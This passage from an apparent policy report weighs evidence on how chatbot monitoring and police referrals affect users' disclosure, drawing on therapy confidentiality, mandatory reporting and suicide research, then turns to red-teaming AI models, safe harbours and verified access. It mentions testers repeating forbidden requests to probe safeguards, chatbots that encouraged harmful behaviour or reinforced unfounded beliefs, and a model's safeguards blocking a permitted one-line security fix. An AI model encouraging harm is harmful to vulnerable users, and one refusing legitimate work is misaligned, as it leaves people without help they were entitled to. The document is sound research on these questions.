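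Neither chatbot mentioned reviewers or the police, and few people expect to get into trouble for saying they are lonely. The companion also differed from the stranger in its whole manner, so memory may not have caused the discomfort. The researchers logged the messages in both groups but did not read them. Participants' beliefs about the chatbot could affect their comfort regardless of what the researchers stored.

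Another group of studies compares people who think they are dealing with a computer with people who think a human is involved. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* reviews earlier work in which those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of disclosing things and tried less hard to make a good impression. Other studies suggest that distrust of AI may cancel this advantage in health care. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026), 5 of 15 participants felt more comfortable or more willing to share with an AI interviewer because they did not feel observed or evaluated.

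If people are candid with chatbots because no human is listening, telling them about human reviewers removes part of the reason. This is the most convincing argument for expecting monitoring to have a chilling effect. However, a small chance that a stranger will later read a conversation is much less intimidating than a person on the other end, so the effect of monitoring should be smaller than the difference in these studies. For most users, it may be too small to notice.

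Some people become guarded once they know they are being monitored. *The Risks of the Observer Effect From Being Watched by AI*, an article in Tech Policy Press, describes its author's study, in which some participants posted less on social media and expressed fewer emotions after they became aware of monitoring. But people on social media already choose their words for an audience, so the finding may not apply to chatbots.

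Monitoring might also reassure some users. *Bridging the Human–AI Trust Gap* describes an experiment on psychological counselling in which half of 200 participants saw material about safety standards. The material described a system for detecting suicidal thoughts within 0.3 seconds, along with privacy protections and technical safeguards. The experiment measured how effective people expected the counselling to be, not what they disclosed. Even if it had measured disclosure, it could not have separated the effect of the detection system from the effect of the privacy promises.

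A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could tell a random half of participants that staff may read their messages and, in rare cases, notify the police. All participants would then discuss with the chatbot something people have reason to hide, such as illegal drug use. Researchers would have to check the answers against information they already had about the participants, because those who say less may simply have less to confess. Testing people with violent or suicidal thoughts would be harder to justify, since the warning might stop some of them from asking for help.

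### Anger at OpenAI and the growth of ChatGPT

The angry posts about OpenAI's August 2025 statement on referring users to the police are a poor guide to how many people changed what they typed. Some of the anger was probably about principle, and a person can object strongly to a company reading private conversations and still use ChatGPT as before. The users with the most to hide may also be the least likely to complain in public.

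ChatGPT's growth doesn't settle the question either. It had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and OpenAI put its total at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The statement clearly didn't cause users to leave en masse, but we don't know how many there would have been without it. Total use also doesn't separate conversations about recipes and spreadsheets from those about abuse and addiction.

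Suppose 5% of 800 million weekly users raised something sensitive in 2025, and 4% of 1.2 billion did so a year later. The number would have risen from 40 million to 48 million, even though the share had fallen by a fifth. That fall wouldn't prove anyone had become more guarded, because the newcomers might just be people who use ChatGPT for work. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would have to follow the same users over time and compare them with similar people who had not heard about the referrals.

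OpenAI's estimate of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking can't serve as a baseline, because the company published it two months after the statement. A series of estimates made with the same method would help, but it would still miss people who had become vaguer about their suicidal thoughts. If the classifier improved between estimates, it could hide a drop in disclosure by finding more of the remaining cases.

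### Who leaves and where they go

Most users who dislike monitoring seem to keep using the chatbot but share a little less. Few of the people Kaleva and colleagues interviewed did more than limit what they disclosed or delete data. Some of their ideas for protecting themselves would not have worked, such as trying to delete a conversation by closing the browser or asking the chatbot to delete it.

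The people most likely to withdraw are those who understand the monitoring, have something specific to fear and can manage without the chatbot. Only two of the 18 participants considered any sexual or reproductive topic too sensitive for a chatbot, and both had technical backgrounds. Two people are weak evidence, but technically skilled users could also most easily set up an alternative. By contrast, a lonely user who finds it easier to confide in Replika than in friends may keep talking even if she has little trust in the company.

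Running a downloaded open model at home takes some technical skill, but anyone can choose a service that promises not to read or store their chats, such as Meta's private WhatsApp mode or DuckDuckGo's chatbot. Tran and colleagues cite studies of organisations in medicine, journalism and fact-checking that adopted open models to avoid exposing patients, clients or their own valuable information. But these organisations were protecting data that belonged to others or had commercial value, and many have technical staff, so we can infer little from their choice about what a private person afraid of a police visit would do.

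No one knows how many individuals have left monitored chatbots because of the monitoring. Download figures can't show this because they include developers, companies and hobbyists. Even a small number could matter if it included a large share of the few users who plan violence, since they have the strongest reason to avoid review. But they don't always avoid it. The Tumbler Ridge user went back to ChatGPT after OpenAI had banned her.

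Harmless users also face drawbacks if they switch to a model that runs on their own computer. Someone with unwanted violent thoughts would no longer have to fear that a reviewer will misunderstand them, but the model may handle such conversations less well than ChatGPT, and no one else would know if the person got worse.

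## How the threat of being reported affects help-seeking

No direct test has shown how the threat of being reported affects help-seeking among chatbot users, so the closest parallel is therapy and other confidential help. Therapists need clients to tell them things they would tell nobody else, but the confidentiality they promise has exceptions. In the United States, therapists can usually break confidentiality when a client seems about to attempt suicide or hurt somebody, and they must report suspected child abuse. Clients who know this have a reason to keep quiet about the thoughts those exceptions cover.

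### Why people hide suicidal thoughts from therapists

In Blanchard and Farber's *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), 66 therapy clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts explained why in short essays. About 46 of them (70%) feared practical consequences, a figure Strobel (2026) repeats in *When the clinician becomes the manager*. Their chief fear was that the therapist would have them confined to a psychiatric hospital against their will, and they believed even mild suicidal thoughts could lead to this. Shame and embarrassment mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if something reduced or limited the threat of hospital.

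All 66 had concealed their thoughts, so the figure doesn't measure how many suicidal clients do so. It may also overstate the role of fear, because it is easier to write that the system is dangerous than to admit shame. Blanchard's 2017 dissertation, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, reports a similar share, nearly three-quarters of 107 concealers, but many of them were probably also among the 66. He notes that men and minorities were under-represented and that he could not tell how many clients were at serious risk.

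Fear of consequences looks less dominant in a much larger study. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, asked 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts whether they had hidden them from a clinician. The share who said they had hidden them ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. The most common reason was "negative internal experiences", at 35.6%, so fear of hospital can't have been the main reason for most of these people. But the researchers may have split practical consequences into several categories, and American clients may fear them more than clients elsewhere do.

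Some people who don't disclose suicidal thoughts are in serious danger. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* describes interviews with patients in Washington State who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a depression questionnaire and attempted suicide within 60 days. One reason patients didn't report such thoughts was fear of what would happen if they did, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018). Other patients may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later.

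People also seem to tell software things they won't tell a person. *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It*, in Psychiatric News, mentions a study in which nearly 60% of people who had reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so some of the denials may have been true. Still, people may well tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts they never mention to a therapist.

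Strobel's own theory is that a patient who feels controlled may keep attending appointments, complete a safety plan and appear cooperative while hiding the intention to die. He offers this as a prediction for others to test and does not argue against safety plans or emergency protection. If he is right, a clinic could not detect this concealment by counting missed appointments.

### Promises of confidentiality and unclear rules

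Not knowing the reporting rules can be enough to stop someone from disclosing suicidal thoughts. For *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* (2026), Ghosh, Tack and colleagues held online focus groups in 2022 and 2023 with 30 people aged 18 to 24 who had recently had suicidal thoughts. Some had hidden these thoughts from professionals because they did not know what a clinician would have to do about them. One participant, who was seeing a university counsellor in another state, hesitated to be honest because "I'm not sure what the reporting laws are". The researchers excluded anyone with a recent intense wish to die, so the study provides little evidence about people in the most immediate danger.

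Learning the rules might have made that student more open or less open. Blanchard and Farber suspected that clients often overestimate the consequences of speaking up. If so, accurate information should help. Chatbot users could easily make the same mistake. OpenAI's published criteria for police referrals concern harm to others, but a suicidal user who reads about an arrest may not realize that self-harm is treated differently.

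Carol Ford and colleagues tested the effect of what doctors say about confidentiality in a randomised trial published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1997. They played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three Californian high schools. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised confidentiality with exceptions in another, and did not mention confidentiality in the third. The students then said whether they would go back to such a doctor.

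| What the doctor said | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 53% |
| Confidential, with exceptions | 62% |
| Completely confidential | 72% |

Hearing either promise also raised the share of students who would disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health from 39% to 47%. Mentioning exceptions lowered the share willing to return by 10 percentage points compared with a complete promise. That share was still 9 points higher than among students who heard no promise, but this difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it could be chance.

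This is the best experimental evidence available, and it suggests that exceptions deter some people without cancelling the benefit of promising confidentiality. But the students were reacting to a recording, and most of them probably had nothing to say that would have triggered an exception. The effect on the few who did could be much stronger than the average. The promise that worked best had no exceptions. Doctors can't honestly make that promise because the law requires them to report child abuse, and neither can an AI company whose staff review conversations.

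### Laws that require a report

Many American states require some professionals to report violence between partners, whatever the victim wants. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 2,462 survivors through the National Domestic Violence Hotline. The laws had made more than a third of them less likely to seek help. When professionals warned survivors about their duty to report, the warning often left survivors without the support they had come for. Reports made matters worse for most of the survivors whose abuse was reported.

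The researchers found respondents through a hotline, so the survey missed anyone who avoided help altogether, which could make the deterrent look weaker than it is. It probably also missed survivors whose problem a report had solved, because they had less reason to call. These biases work in opposite directions, so the true share could be higher or lower than a third.

In *It Would've Been So Beautiful*, Shaw, Bailey and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in one northeastern state who had been sexually assaulted as adolescents. Nurses there had to report every patient under 18 to child protective services, which contacted the patient's parents and often the attacker, then sent the case to the police and prosecutors. A teenager who had no wrongdoing to hide and wanted only medical care could therefore set off an investigation at home and in court, and lose control over what happened next.

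Mandatory reporting had deterred 16 of the 21 survivors from seeking formal help. Two more said it would have deterred them if they had known about it, and it did not matter to the other three. Most participants came through support organisations, and for some the assault was decades in the past, so the exact proportion means little. In India, where every adult must report child sexual abuse, adolescents also avoid asking for sexual health services or counselling in case somebody tells the police, according to *Caught between confidentiality and compulsion*, a review of reporting laws.

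A legal duty for AI companies to report violence, like the one Giansante proposes, could have the same effect if it covered users who describe violence done to them. A woman might ask a chatbot whether her husband's behaviour counts as abuse because she isn't ready for anyone else to know. If the company had to report what she said, she would have good reason not to ask.

### The Tarasoff ruling and its effect on homicide

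Most American rules on what therapists must do about a dangerous client stem from one killing. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could work out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. He stopped going to therapy. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

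Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients seriously threaten. Depending on the case, a therapist might have to warn the victim, tell the police or take some other reasonable step. Many other states adopted a version of this duty, while some only permit therapists to give a warning. Justice William Clark dissented from the ruling, predicting that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts, which would lead to more violence.

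The police already knew about Poddar in the Tarasoff case, which people usually cite as an argument for speaking up. They met him, judged him harmless and may have helped to end the treatment that had revealed the threat. Nobody warned Tarasoff herself. An AI company that reports a user to the police can't assume that it has protected anyone, especially if officers have to assess the user from only a short conversation.

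The economist Griffin Edwards tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States adopted the duty at different times and in different forms, so he could compare how homicide rates changed in states with and without it. He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%. This might be because patients stopped confiding in their therapists, or because therapists turned away patients who seemed violent.

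The estimate is hard to believe. The United States had roughly 20,000 homicides a year in the 1980s, so a 5% increase nationwide would be about 1,000 extra killings a year. Most killers were not in therapy and had no plans to start. If people who would otherwise have confided in a therapist committed one homicide in ten, the laws would have had to raise killings by that group by half. If the estimate were right, it would be a powerful argument against referrals, because a rule meant to save lives would have led to more killings.

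The timing of the laws also makes their effect hard to isolate. States adopted them during decades when homicide rose and fell sharply, partly because of the crack cocaine trade, and by different amounts in different places. Edwards could control for lasting differences between states and for national trends, but not for every local change that happened to coincide with a new law. He also had no data on whether patients left therapy or said less, so that explanation is a guess even if the correlation is real. In a survey by Daniel Givelber and colleagues, many therapists outside California already believed in the early 1980s that the ruling bound them, so the laws may have changed therapists' legal duties more than their behavior.

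Clark's prediction remains plausible, and Edwards offers some support for it. But the evidence that people hide suicidal thoughts from professionals is much stronger than the evidence that reporting rules cause murders. We know very little about how much the threat of a report changes what users with violent thoughts disclose, and these are the users OpenAI's referral policy covers.

### Fear of police, hospital, family and judgement

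People who say they are afraid to speak up may fear being held in a psychiatric ward, being visited by police, upsetting their family or permanently changing how a friend treats them. An AI company can promise not to call the police, but it has no control over whether a hospital lets someone go home.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a survey of 202 American adults who had used a chatbot for emotional support in the past year. All had recent mental health problems, and about half had thought about suicide in that time. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier survey of 53 people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. Both surveys asked why people had chosen a chatbot over a person.

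Two other studies found fears that these surveys didn't ask about separately. For *I just held it to myself*, Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had been suicidal during pregnancy or in the year after birth. For *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, Roske, Ragnini and colleagues (2026) analysed popular TikTok videos about lying to therapists and doctors, 90 of which gave a reason for lying.

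| What people feared or wanted to avoid | How common it was |
|---|---|
| Burdening or worrying someone | 62% of the users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Judgement or misunderstanding | 53% of the same users, and 33% of those surveyed by Ajmani and colleagues (judgement only) |
| What might happen after telling a professional | 21% of the users surveyed by Varadarajan and colleagues |
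| A stay in hospital | 17 of the 90 videos studied by Roske and colleagues |
| Parents knowing about the symptoms | 8 of the same 90 videos |
| Seeming an unfit mother | Most of the 13 people interviewed by Kobylski and colleagues |

The table has no row for police because none of these studies counted fear of them separately, though survivors of adolescent assault did worry about unwanted police involvement. Fear of police and fear of hospital overlap, because officers often take suicidal people to hospital. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, add that an emergency visit can be especially dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence.

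More of these users, though, were concerned about personal relationships than about the authorities. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people for their single most important reason, 49% gave one about relationships, such as not wanting to worry anyone. Only 6% named distrust of the care system or fear of what a professional might do. A promise never to contact the police would therefore remove a fear that few of them put first. An alert to a relative, though it sounds gentler than a referral, would do what many of them had hoped to avoid by talking to software.

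People can also fear practical consequences. One participant cared for her husband, who had Alzheimer's disease, and had nobody to look after him if either of them went into hospital. She would need to find another carer, and neither a kind chatbot nor a well-worded privacy policy would solve that problem.

Most people may accept automated detection if it leads to care. For *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022) interviewed 62 patients in three American health systems about software that estimates suicide risk from medical records. At first, 42 reacted positively, 12 were ambivalent and eight were opposed. But 13 worried that a high score could lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment or to legal trouble. One patient's first question was "what are you going to do to me?" Some of the patients had already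 been through involuntary hospitalisation or a police check at home.

The flags in these medical systems are the closest medical equivalent to a flag on a chatbot conversation, and patients' approval of them is encouraging. However, these flags led to a conversation with a clinician or case manager, and the data stayed within medical care. One patient said this was why it wasn't much of an invasion of privacy. That fits contextual integrity, the privacy theory Cheon and colleagues use, so we can infer little from these patients' approval about how people would view a company that passes conversations to the police.

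### What people in crisis want from a chatbot

Varadarajan and colleagues asked the same 202 people to imagine that someone tells a chatbot they are thinking about killing themselves and that part of them wants to do it. Participants ranked six possible responses, and their favourite was the one in which the chatbot acknowledged what the person had said and then showed standard crisis resources, such as a helpline number. They were split on connecting the person to a human immediately, which 22% ranked first and 25% ranked last.

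The researchers then measured how far each participant preferred resources or a human to further conversation. Three of the six responses offered resources or a human, and the other three kept the conversation going by, for example, asking what kind of help the person wanted. The score was:

preference = average rank of the three conversational responses − average rank of the three others

The score can range from −3 to +3. Since the best response has rank 1, a positive score means that someone preferred resources or a human. The average was +1.30 among people who had not thought about suicide in the past year, +0.54 among those who had, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of serious risk.

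The people who most need intervention seem to want it least, as one would expect if experience had taught them to fear it. But a score of 0.07 means that the highest-risk group was close to indifferent on average, not opposed to outside help. Respondents were also judging a hypothetical message. None of the six responses involved telling the police or a relative without the person's agreement, so the survey doesn't show how many would accept that.

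Participants who had used a chatbot that promised to keep their conversation confidential also had mixed views on whether it should. People who had received more of these promises tended to rely more on AI (a correlation of 0.28), although the promises may not have caused the reliance. When participants rated seven qualities they wanted in a chatbot, openness about the limits of privacy scored 4.34 out of 5, second only to honesty about uncertainty and the chatbot's own limitations. Warmth came last, at 3.99. This suggests they would rather know who can read their messages than have a chatbot reassure them.

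About 89% of survey participants had used a chatbot that suggested professional or crisis support, and most approved of the suggestion. But the survey found no clear link between receiving such suggestions and contacting a professional. The odds ratio was 1.09, where 1 means no link, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.66 to 1.86, so the suggestions might have reduced contact or increased it considerably. This doesn't show that the suggestions don't work, partly because many participants were already in therapy or taking medication, and chatbots may suggest professional help more often to people who are doing badly.

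Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were more clearly linked to contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00). Again, this could be because chatbots make these suggestions to people who have mentioned a friend. Oddly, though, people who avoided others for fear of burdening them seemed to respond more to suggestions to contact a friend than to suggestions to contact a clinic, perhaps because they needed permission to reach out more than they needed information.

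Helplines may also be a poor alternative for people who fear being reported. More than half of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey had never tried one, and only three said they would often or always be likely to use one in a crisis. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that helpline staff sometimes call the police when they think someone is in immediate danger, and that some people avoid helplines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. A chatbot that responds to every mention of suicide with a helpline number therefore refers these people to a service they already avoid.

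Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that such template replies mainly protect companies from lawsuits and may discourage people from asking for help again. They want chatbots to stay in the conversation, ask directly about danger and help the person plan a next step, for example by practising a call to a helpline. Several of them work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes a chatbot and would benefit from the legal protection they propose for developers. The proposal is still sensible, but nobody has yet shown that it saves more lives than giving people a helpline number.

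### When silence is the greater danger

Some people keep their suicidal thoughts secret because they don't want anyone to stop them. Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025) quotes from a suicide note its author wrote to her parents at 25, which they never had to read: "I kept this to myself on purpose." She remembered the note after reading a *New York Times* essay by a mother whose daughter had confided in ChatGPT before killing herself. If someone confides only in a chatbot, keeping the secret can mean that nobody who could help finds out.

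This situation isn't rare among people who use chatbots for support. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 16% said that AI was their only source of support, and 70% of those had thought about suicide in the past year. Confiding in a chatbot may also be unsafe. Of all participants, 54% had used one that encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. It is hard to justify leaving someone alone with such a system on the grounds of respecting their privacy.

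Some users want a human to step in. Besides the 22% who ranked an immediate connection first, the researchers describe a Reddit user who wondered whether setting off all of a chatbot's safety systems would bring a real person, and whether there was a less extreme way to reach one. Kaveladze and colleagues report that, in a survey by Ajmani and colleagues, most people in crisis wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to outside services. A feature that lets users name a trusted contact in advance could help such people. But people who want to talk to somebody don't necessarily want a company to call their parents, let alone the police.

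Nobody can predict suicide well enough to alert someone only when necessary. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that only three or four in a hundred people at high risk would kill themselves over the next couple of years. Most alerts would therefore concern people who would have survived anyway. Many might still welcome help, but others would face a frightened family or a forced stay in hospital and learn not to mention suicide again.

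The net effect of alerts on suicide attempts depends on how many users they deter from seeking help. Suppose 1,000 suicidal users would confide in a chatbot that never alerted anyone, and that these conversations would prevent ten suicide attempts. Suppose also that alerting another person would prevent five more if all 1,000 still confided, for a total of 15. If alerts made a third of the users keep quiet, the conversations and alerts together would prevent only ten attempts among the remaining 667, the same number as without alerts. If more than a third kept quiet, alerts would lead to more attempts than they prevented.

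These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The calculation also assumes that alerts never harm anyone and that the people who stop confiding are at average risk. If the people in the most danger stop confiding first, alerts could do more harm than good even if far fewer than a third of users stopped. That is a real possibility, because in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the people with the most signs of risk were also the least interested in resources or contact with a human.

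## What encourages or deters reports of flaws and misuse

To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a tester has to ask it to. A classifier may score that request the same as a criminal's, because the tester and the criminal differ mainly in what they intend to do with the answer. Careful testing looks even more like misuse, because a tester who needs to know whether a safeguard fails regularly will repeat and vary the forbidden request. A provider that looks for patterns across conversations then sees a user who keeps trying after every refusal. The tester may lose an account or face a lawsuit for work that would have led to a flaw report the provider needs.

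Criminals can also claim to be researchers, so providers have to check people beforehand, judge their conduct afterwards, or do some of both. Software companies have had the same problem for decades, and there is some evidence of how it affects people who find flaws.

### Legal threats in software security

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) lets them sue people who get round the technical protection on copyrighted works, which can include the software in a printer or a baby monitor. When security researchers asked for an exemption from the DMCA, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected that the researchers had offered very little evidence that the law stopped anybody from testing. Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues (2017) set out to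 collect such evidence in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*.

In a survey of 110 people who look for security vulnerabilities, more than 38% agreed that legal concerns had led them not to study a particular product, and 22% had received a legal threat over their work. Two had been defendants in court. Some had kept quiet about flaws they had found, including one who "sat on a vuln for a decade".

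The 38% is a rough figure. Only 8% of the people invited took part fully, and those with a grievance had more reason to respond. The answers are also not very consistent, since a quarter of the people who said they had never feared legal action also agreed that legal concerns had put them off a product. A more direct question gives a lower number. About half of respondents had feared legal action, and about half of those, or roughly a quarter of the total, had changed or dropped a project because of it. That is still a lot of testing to lose, and the Business Software Alliance was wrong to imply that the problem might not exist.

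Gamero-Garrido and colleagues also had four well-established researchers, two academic and two independent, ask 75 companies for permission to test a product. Companies said yes to 13 of 33 requests from the academics and only 2 of 20 from the independent researchers, whom they mostly ignored. These counts exclude requests that may never have arrived and exchanges that the team broke off. With only two people in each group, the gap may partly reflect who they were. Still, independent researchers seem to have more trouble getting permission, even though they have less protection without university lawyers to defend them.

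The Awareness and Adoption Group, a working group of the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), surveyed 414 researchers in 2016. *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions* reports that although 60% named the threat of legal action as a reason to hesitate before reporting a flaw, 92% normally did report flaws to the company or to an organisation that coordinates such reports. Only 4% normally told nobody, but that figure is probably too low because the group recruited through the press, social media and personal contacts, and people who had given up on reporting were unlikely to answer.

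Together, the two surveys suggest that legal fear deters people more from examining a product than from reporting a flaw they have already found. If that also holds for AI, legal fear would mostly prevent people from running tests, and a provider's count of flaw reports would not show the missing tests.

### What safe harbours and bounties changed

Software companies responded with safe harbours and with bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws under published rules. The legal threat also eased in 2022, when the US Department of Justice announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research.

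Money seems to matter less than one might expect. Only 15% of the researchers in the NTIA survey expected payment for a report, while 70% expected the company to keep in touch with them about it. Some 95% expected to hear when the company had fixed the flaw, but only 58% heard, and more than a quarter had published a flaw after a company missed a deadline. The working group concluded that bounty programmes may help mainly by giving researchers clear rules and somebody to talk to. That is plausible, but the survey didn't cover whether bounties influenced which products people chose to test, and fear of legal action seems to do the most harm by deterring people from testing some products at all.

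It is harder to show that safe harbours increase the number of reports. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that companies with a published disclosure policy granted permission more often, but the difference could be due to chance. Neither survey compared the amount of testing before and after a company adopted a safe harbour. A quarter of researchers say the threat that safe harbours remove has changed their plans. Removing it ought to lead to more testing, but this is an inference from what they say.

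### Extending safe harbour to AI

A conventional safe harbour covers somebody who finds a way into other people's accounts but may not cover somebody who gets a chatbot to write hate speech, although the company would presumably want to know about both. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that most safe harbours at leading AI companies had this gap, and that the companies' terms prohibited much of the testing that would reveal harmful behaviour. They asked companies to make two promises.

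Under a legal safe harbour, an AI company would not sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their access as authorised and waive any terms of service that forbid the testing. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts. This matters because researchers need those accounts for the rest of their work, and a company can close an account much more easily than it can sue. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details of the flaws confidential for an agreed time, usually 90 days.

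The hard part is recognising a good-faith tester, and Longpre and colleagues describe a way to do it:

1. Researchers register their project in advance, with their names, institution, topics and timetable.
2. When the company flags an account, it looks for a matching registration. If there is none, it can suspend the account as usual.
3. If there is one, the company checks whether the institution is a recognised one, whether the violations fit the project, and whether the researcher has kept to the disclosure rules.
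4. If it still has doubts, it can suspend the account and contact the institution, and the researcher can appeal, ideally to somebody independent.

This would probably work well for a university laboratory, but it would do much less for independent researchers, who already have the most trouble getting permission. Longpre and colleagues would also let non-profit organisations vouch for people. That would help, but people who find a flaw by accident won't have registered anything beforehand.

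Another objection is that a safe harbour could help criminals. Longpre and colleagues argue that it wouldn't, because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. That works for lawsuits, which come after the fact, but less well for account suspensions, because a company can't take back dangerous information that someone extracted while their account stayed open. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that this trade-off needs more study. A company could reasonably offer legal protection to everyone and protection from suspension only to people it has checked.

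Neither promise mentions referrals to the police. A researcher who poses as a user planning a massacre, to test how the chatbot responds, might produce a conversation that meets OpenAI's criteria for a referral. Reviewers could check the register before referring someone, as well as before banning them, though registration wouldn't prove that the person was harmless. No company can promise immunity from criminal law, and some of the material a tester might try to generate is itself illegal.

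The evidence that AI companies deter testers is weaker than the evidence from software. Longpre and colleagues know of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, but withhold most details to protect the researchers. In the case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised. Their claim that fear of suspension leads researchers to delay work or choose tamer subjects rests only on informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. As they point out, those discussions left out anyone who had been too worried to start, so they can't show how common these effects are.

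After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". But a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

A safe harbour also leaves open how researchers should disclose what they find. In software, they usually tell the company privately and give it time to fix the flaw. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this only for security vulnerabilities, which its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* defines as flaws that people widely agree are undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do real harm, and that have a feasible technical fix. These include a few of the most serious weaknesses in safeguards. Most of Transluce's findings are behavioural flaws, a separate category that includes patterns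 that may harm users' wellbeing.

The distinction is sensible. If a chatbot tends to agree with users' delusions, there may be no single fix to wait for, and users could protect themselves if they knew about it. Rules that required researchers to keep quiet until the company had dealt with the problem might silence them indefinitely.

### What providers offer testers now

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against good-faith testers and to support them if somebody else does. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have kept tighter control of outside testing. HackerOne's legal chief told him that the Justice Department's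 2022 policy may not cover all AI research. HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing, but she is right that a policy written for security flaws may not protect somebody who studies a chatbot's bias.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since also offered verified access. Security professionals who pass a check get a model that refuses fewer of their requests. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, described both programmes in July 2026. The table combines its account with Johnson's and with a user's description of Anthropic's requirements.

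| Arrangement | Who it is for | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy | People who look for vulnerabilities in good faith | They may do only what is needed to prove the flaw, and must coordinate publication with Anthropic |
| OpenAI's red-teaming network | Testers whom OpenAI selects | OpenAI commissions the work, in some cases only five to ten hours a year |
| OpenAI's researcher access programme | Applicants who study subjects such as safety and misuse | Researchers have to apply |
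| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals | Applicants show identity documents, wait several working days and give up any exemption from data retention |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Security professionals | Riskier work, such as building a working attack to test a fix, needs further approval |

Verified access mostly helps people who use a model to test other software and does little for those who test the model itself. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers tests of its own systems, but it defines good faith as looking for a "vulnerability" in "information systems", which describes a server security flaw better than bad advice to a suicidal teenager. OpenAI's arrangements for safety researchers come closer to covering tests of the model, but OpenAI chooses who takes part. Outsiders who want to publish embarrassing findings about ChatGPT have the weakest protection,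 though their findings may well be the most useful.

Even some of the people verified access is meant for complain about it. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude to look for security problems in a product he was working on. Claude found one that needed only a one-line fix, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped it. He objected to handing over a passport and waiting days for permission to protect his own service, and pointed out that criminals can use models without safeguards. This is one angry blog post, but InternetUA reports similar frustration among professionals, some of whom say that even after verification the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next.

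Some vulnerability researchers have moved part of their work to models on their own computers. The technical director of Crowdfense, a security company, said that his colleagues use the leading commercial models mainly to work out how programs function, and look for vulnerabilities on local systems. They do this partly because of refusals, but also because an unknown vulnerability can be worth millions of dollars and they don't want its details on anyone else's servers. Monitoring could therefore put them off even if the model never refused. This shift is better documented than departures by private users who fear a police visit, but the evidence is still only a few professionals' statements. It also doesn't show that AI providers receive fewer flaw reports, because these researchers were looking for flaws in other companies' products.

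New laws may not help researchers report flaws. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in any of ten US state bills on advanced AI, which regulate developers rather than researchers. But one bill, in Michigan, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", and a cautious company could respond by refusing more requests from people who defend systems.

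### Cathedral and Anthropic

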